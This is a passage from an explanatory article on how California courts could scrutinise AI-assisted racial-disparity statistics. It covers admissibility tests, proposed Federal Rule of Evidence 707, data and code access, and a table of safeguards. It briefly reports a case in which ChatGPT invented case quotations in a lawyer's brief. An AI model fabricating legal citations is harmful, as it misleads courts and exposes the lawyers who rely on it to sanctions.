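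### How a court can test the analysis

Redo.io is meant mainly for discovery motions and prima facie showings, the stages where courts examine statistics least. At the evidentiary hearing, California's Racial Justice Act allows statistics, aggregate data and out-of-court statements that the judge finds trustworthy and reliable. The judge may still find this evidence unconvincing, and lawyers can still dispute whether the state's usual limits on expert evidence apply.

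Two of those limits matter here. Under *People v. Kelly* (1976), a new scientific technique must be generally accepted by scientists in the field, and the expert must have used it correctly. Relative risk and chi-square would easily meet that test, but a language model's interpretation of them might not. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the state Supreme Court held that judges must exclude expert opinion that is speculative or unsupported by the material the expert relies on. The expert in that case had estimated a small dental-implant company's lost profits by comparing it with the largest companies in the industry. Comparing a first-time robber with a cohort of people who have killed would have the same flaw.

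The district attorneys' association worries that nobody can cross-examine a table. The solution is to require a witness who can explain how and why the analyst built the cohort. The language model's prose need not be evidence, since the judge can rely on the counts, the code and the witness's testimony.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. The evidence would have to help the court, rest on sufficient data, and come from reliable methods that were reliably applied. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a guide from the law firm Proskauer, describes objections to the proposal. Some commenters thought the rule would cover too much, such as ordinary location data. Others feared that the cost of technical experts would put poorer litigants at a disadvantage.

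The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action for now on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 and planned further study of a revised version, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee also planned a small conference for autumn 2026 and that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is more than three years away at the earliest. If adopted, the rule would not bind California's state courts, though their judges could borrow its test.

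Lawyers already have to check what they file. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 after ChatGPT invented most of the quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief. A lawyer can easily catch a false quotation by reading the case. Statistics take more work to check, though some checks are quick. A lawyer can recalculate a relative risk from four counts in a minute, and could have caught the reversed "DSL" conclusion by looking up the abbreviation. But to check whether the filter picked the right enhancements, a lawyer has to read the query and some of the cases it selected.

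The other side needs the data and code to do the same. Redo.io publishes much of its material, while Sicuro keeps its code private. Riverside's contract gives the county the data, studies and reports that the firm prepares, so a defendant has a good argument that these are in the state's possession. The defendant's claim to the code is less certain. In an unpublished 2015 ruling, the Court of Appeal let the maker of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA mixtures, withhold its source code from a murder defendant as a trade secret. The argument for secrecy is weaker for disparity statistics, because an analyst can describe a regression or a filter fully enough for someone else to repeat it.

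For cases where prosecutors can't produce the data at all, Sutton points to a federal employment case against the US Navy, in which the courts refused to blame the workers for gaps in their statistics when only the Navy had the missing information. California judges don't have to follow that reasoning, but doing so would discourage prosecutors' offices from keeping poor records.

### Workable safeguards

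| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic log of every cohort and result | Searching for a convenient gap | Searches outside the platform |
| Counts, rates and a definition of the outcome at the start of each report | A conclusion that reverses who fared worse | A badly chosen cohort |
| A result of "too few cases to tell" | A false all-clear for a small group | Whether that group faces a disparity |
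| A rerun by the other side with the same data | Wrong offence codes and double counting | Errors in the original records |
| Readers who check a random sample of files without knowing race | Unrecorded guns, injuries and prior convictions | Bias in the police reports |
| An independent expert whom the judge appoints | Choices that favour whoever paid for the analysis | Facts that nobody recorded |
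| Restricted access to records about individuals | Attempts to identify prisoners | Misuse by people with access |

The first three need only software changes, so judges could reasonably expect them even at the discovery stage. Reading files and hiring experts cost far more and make sense mainly for an evidentiary hearing. Sutton doubts that courts could appoint independent experts in many cases. A county could reduce the need for them by preparing one cleaned dataset for both sides and having an independent expert check it once instead of for every defendant. An error in that dataset would affect every claim in the county, so lawyers in later cases would still need the right to challenge it. Riverside County already owns the data that Sicuro has cleaned for it, so much of the expensive work is done.
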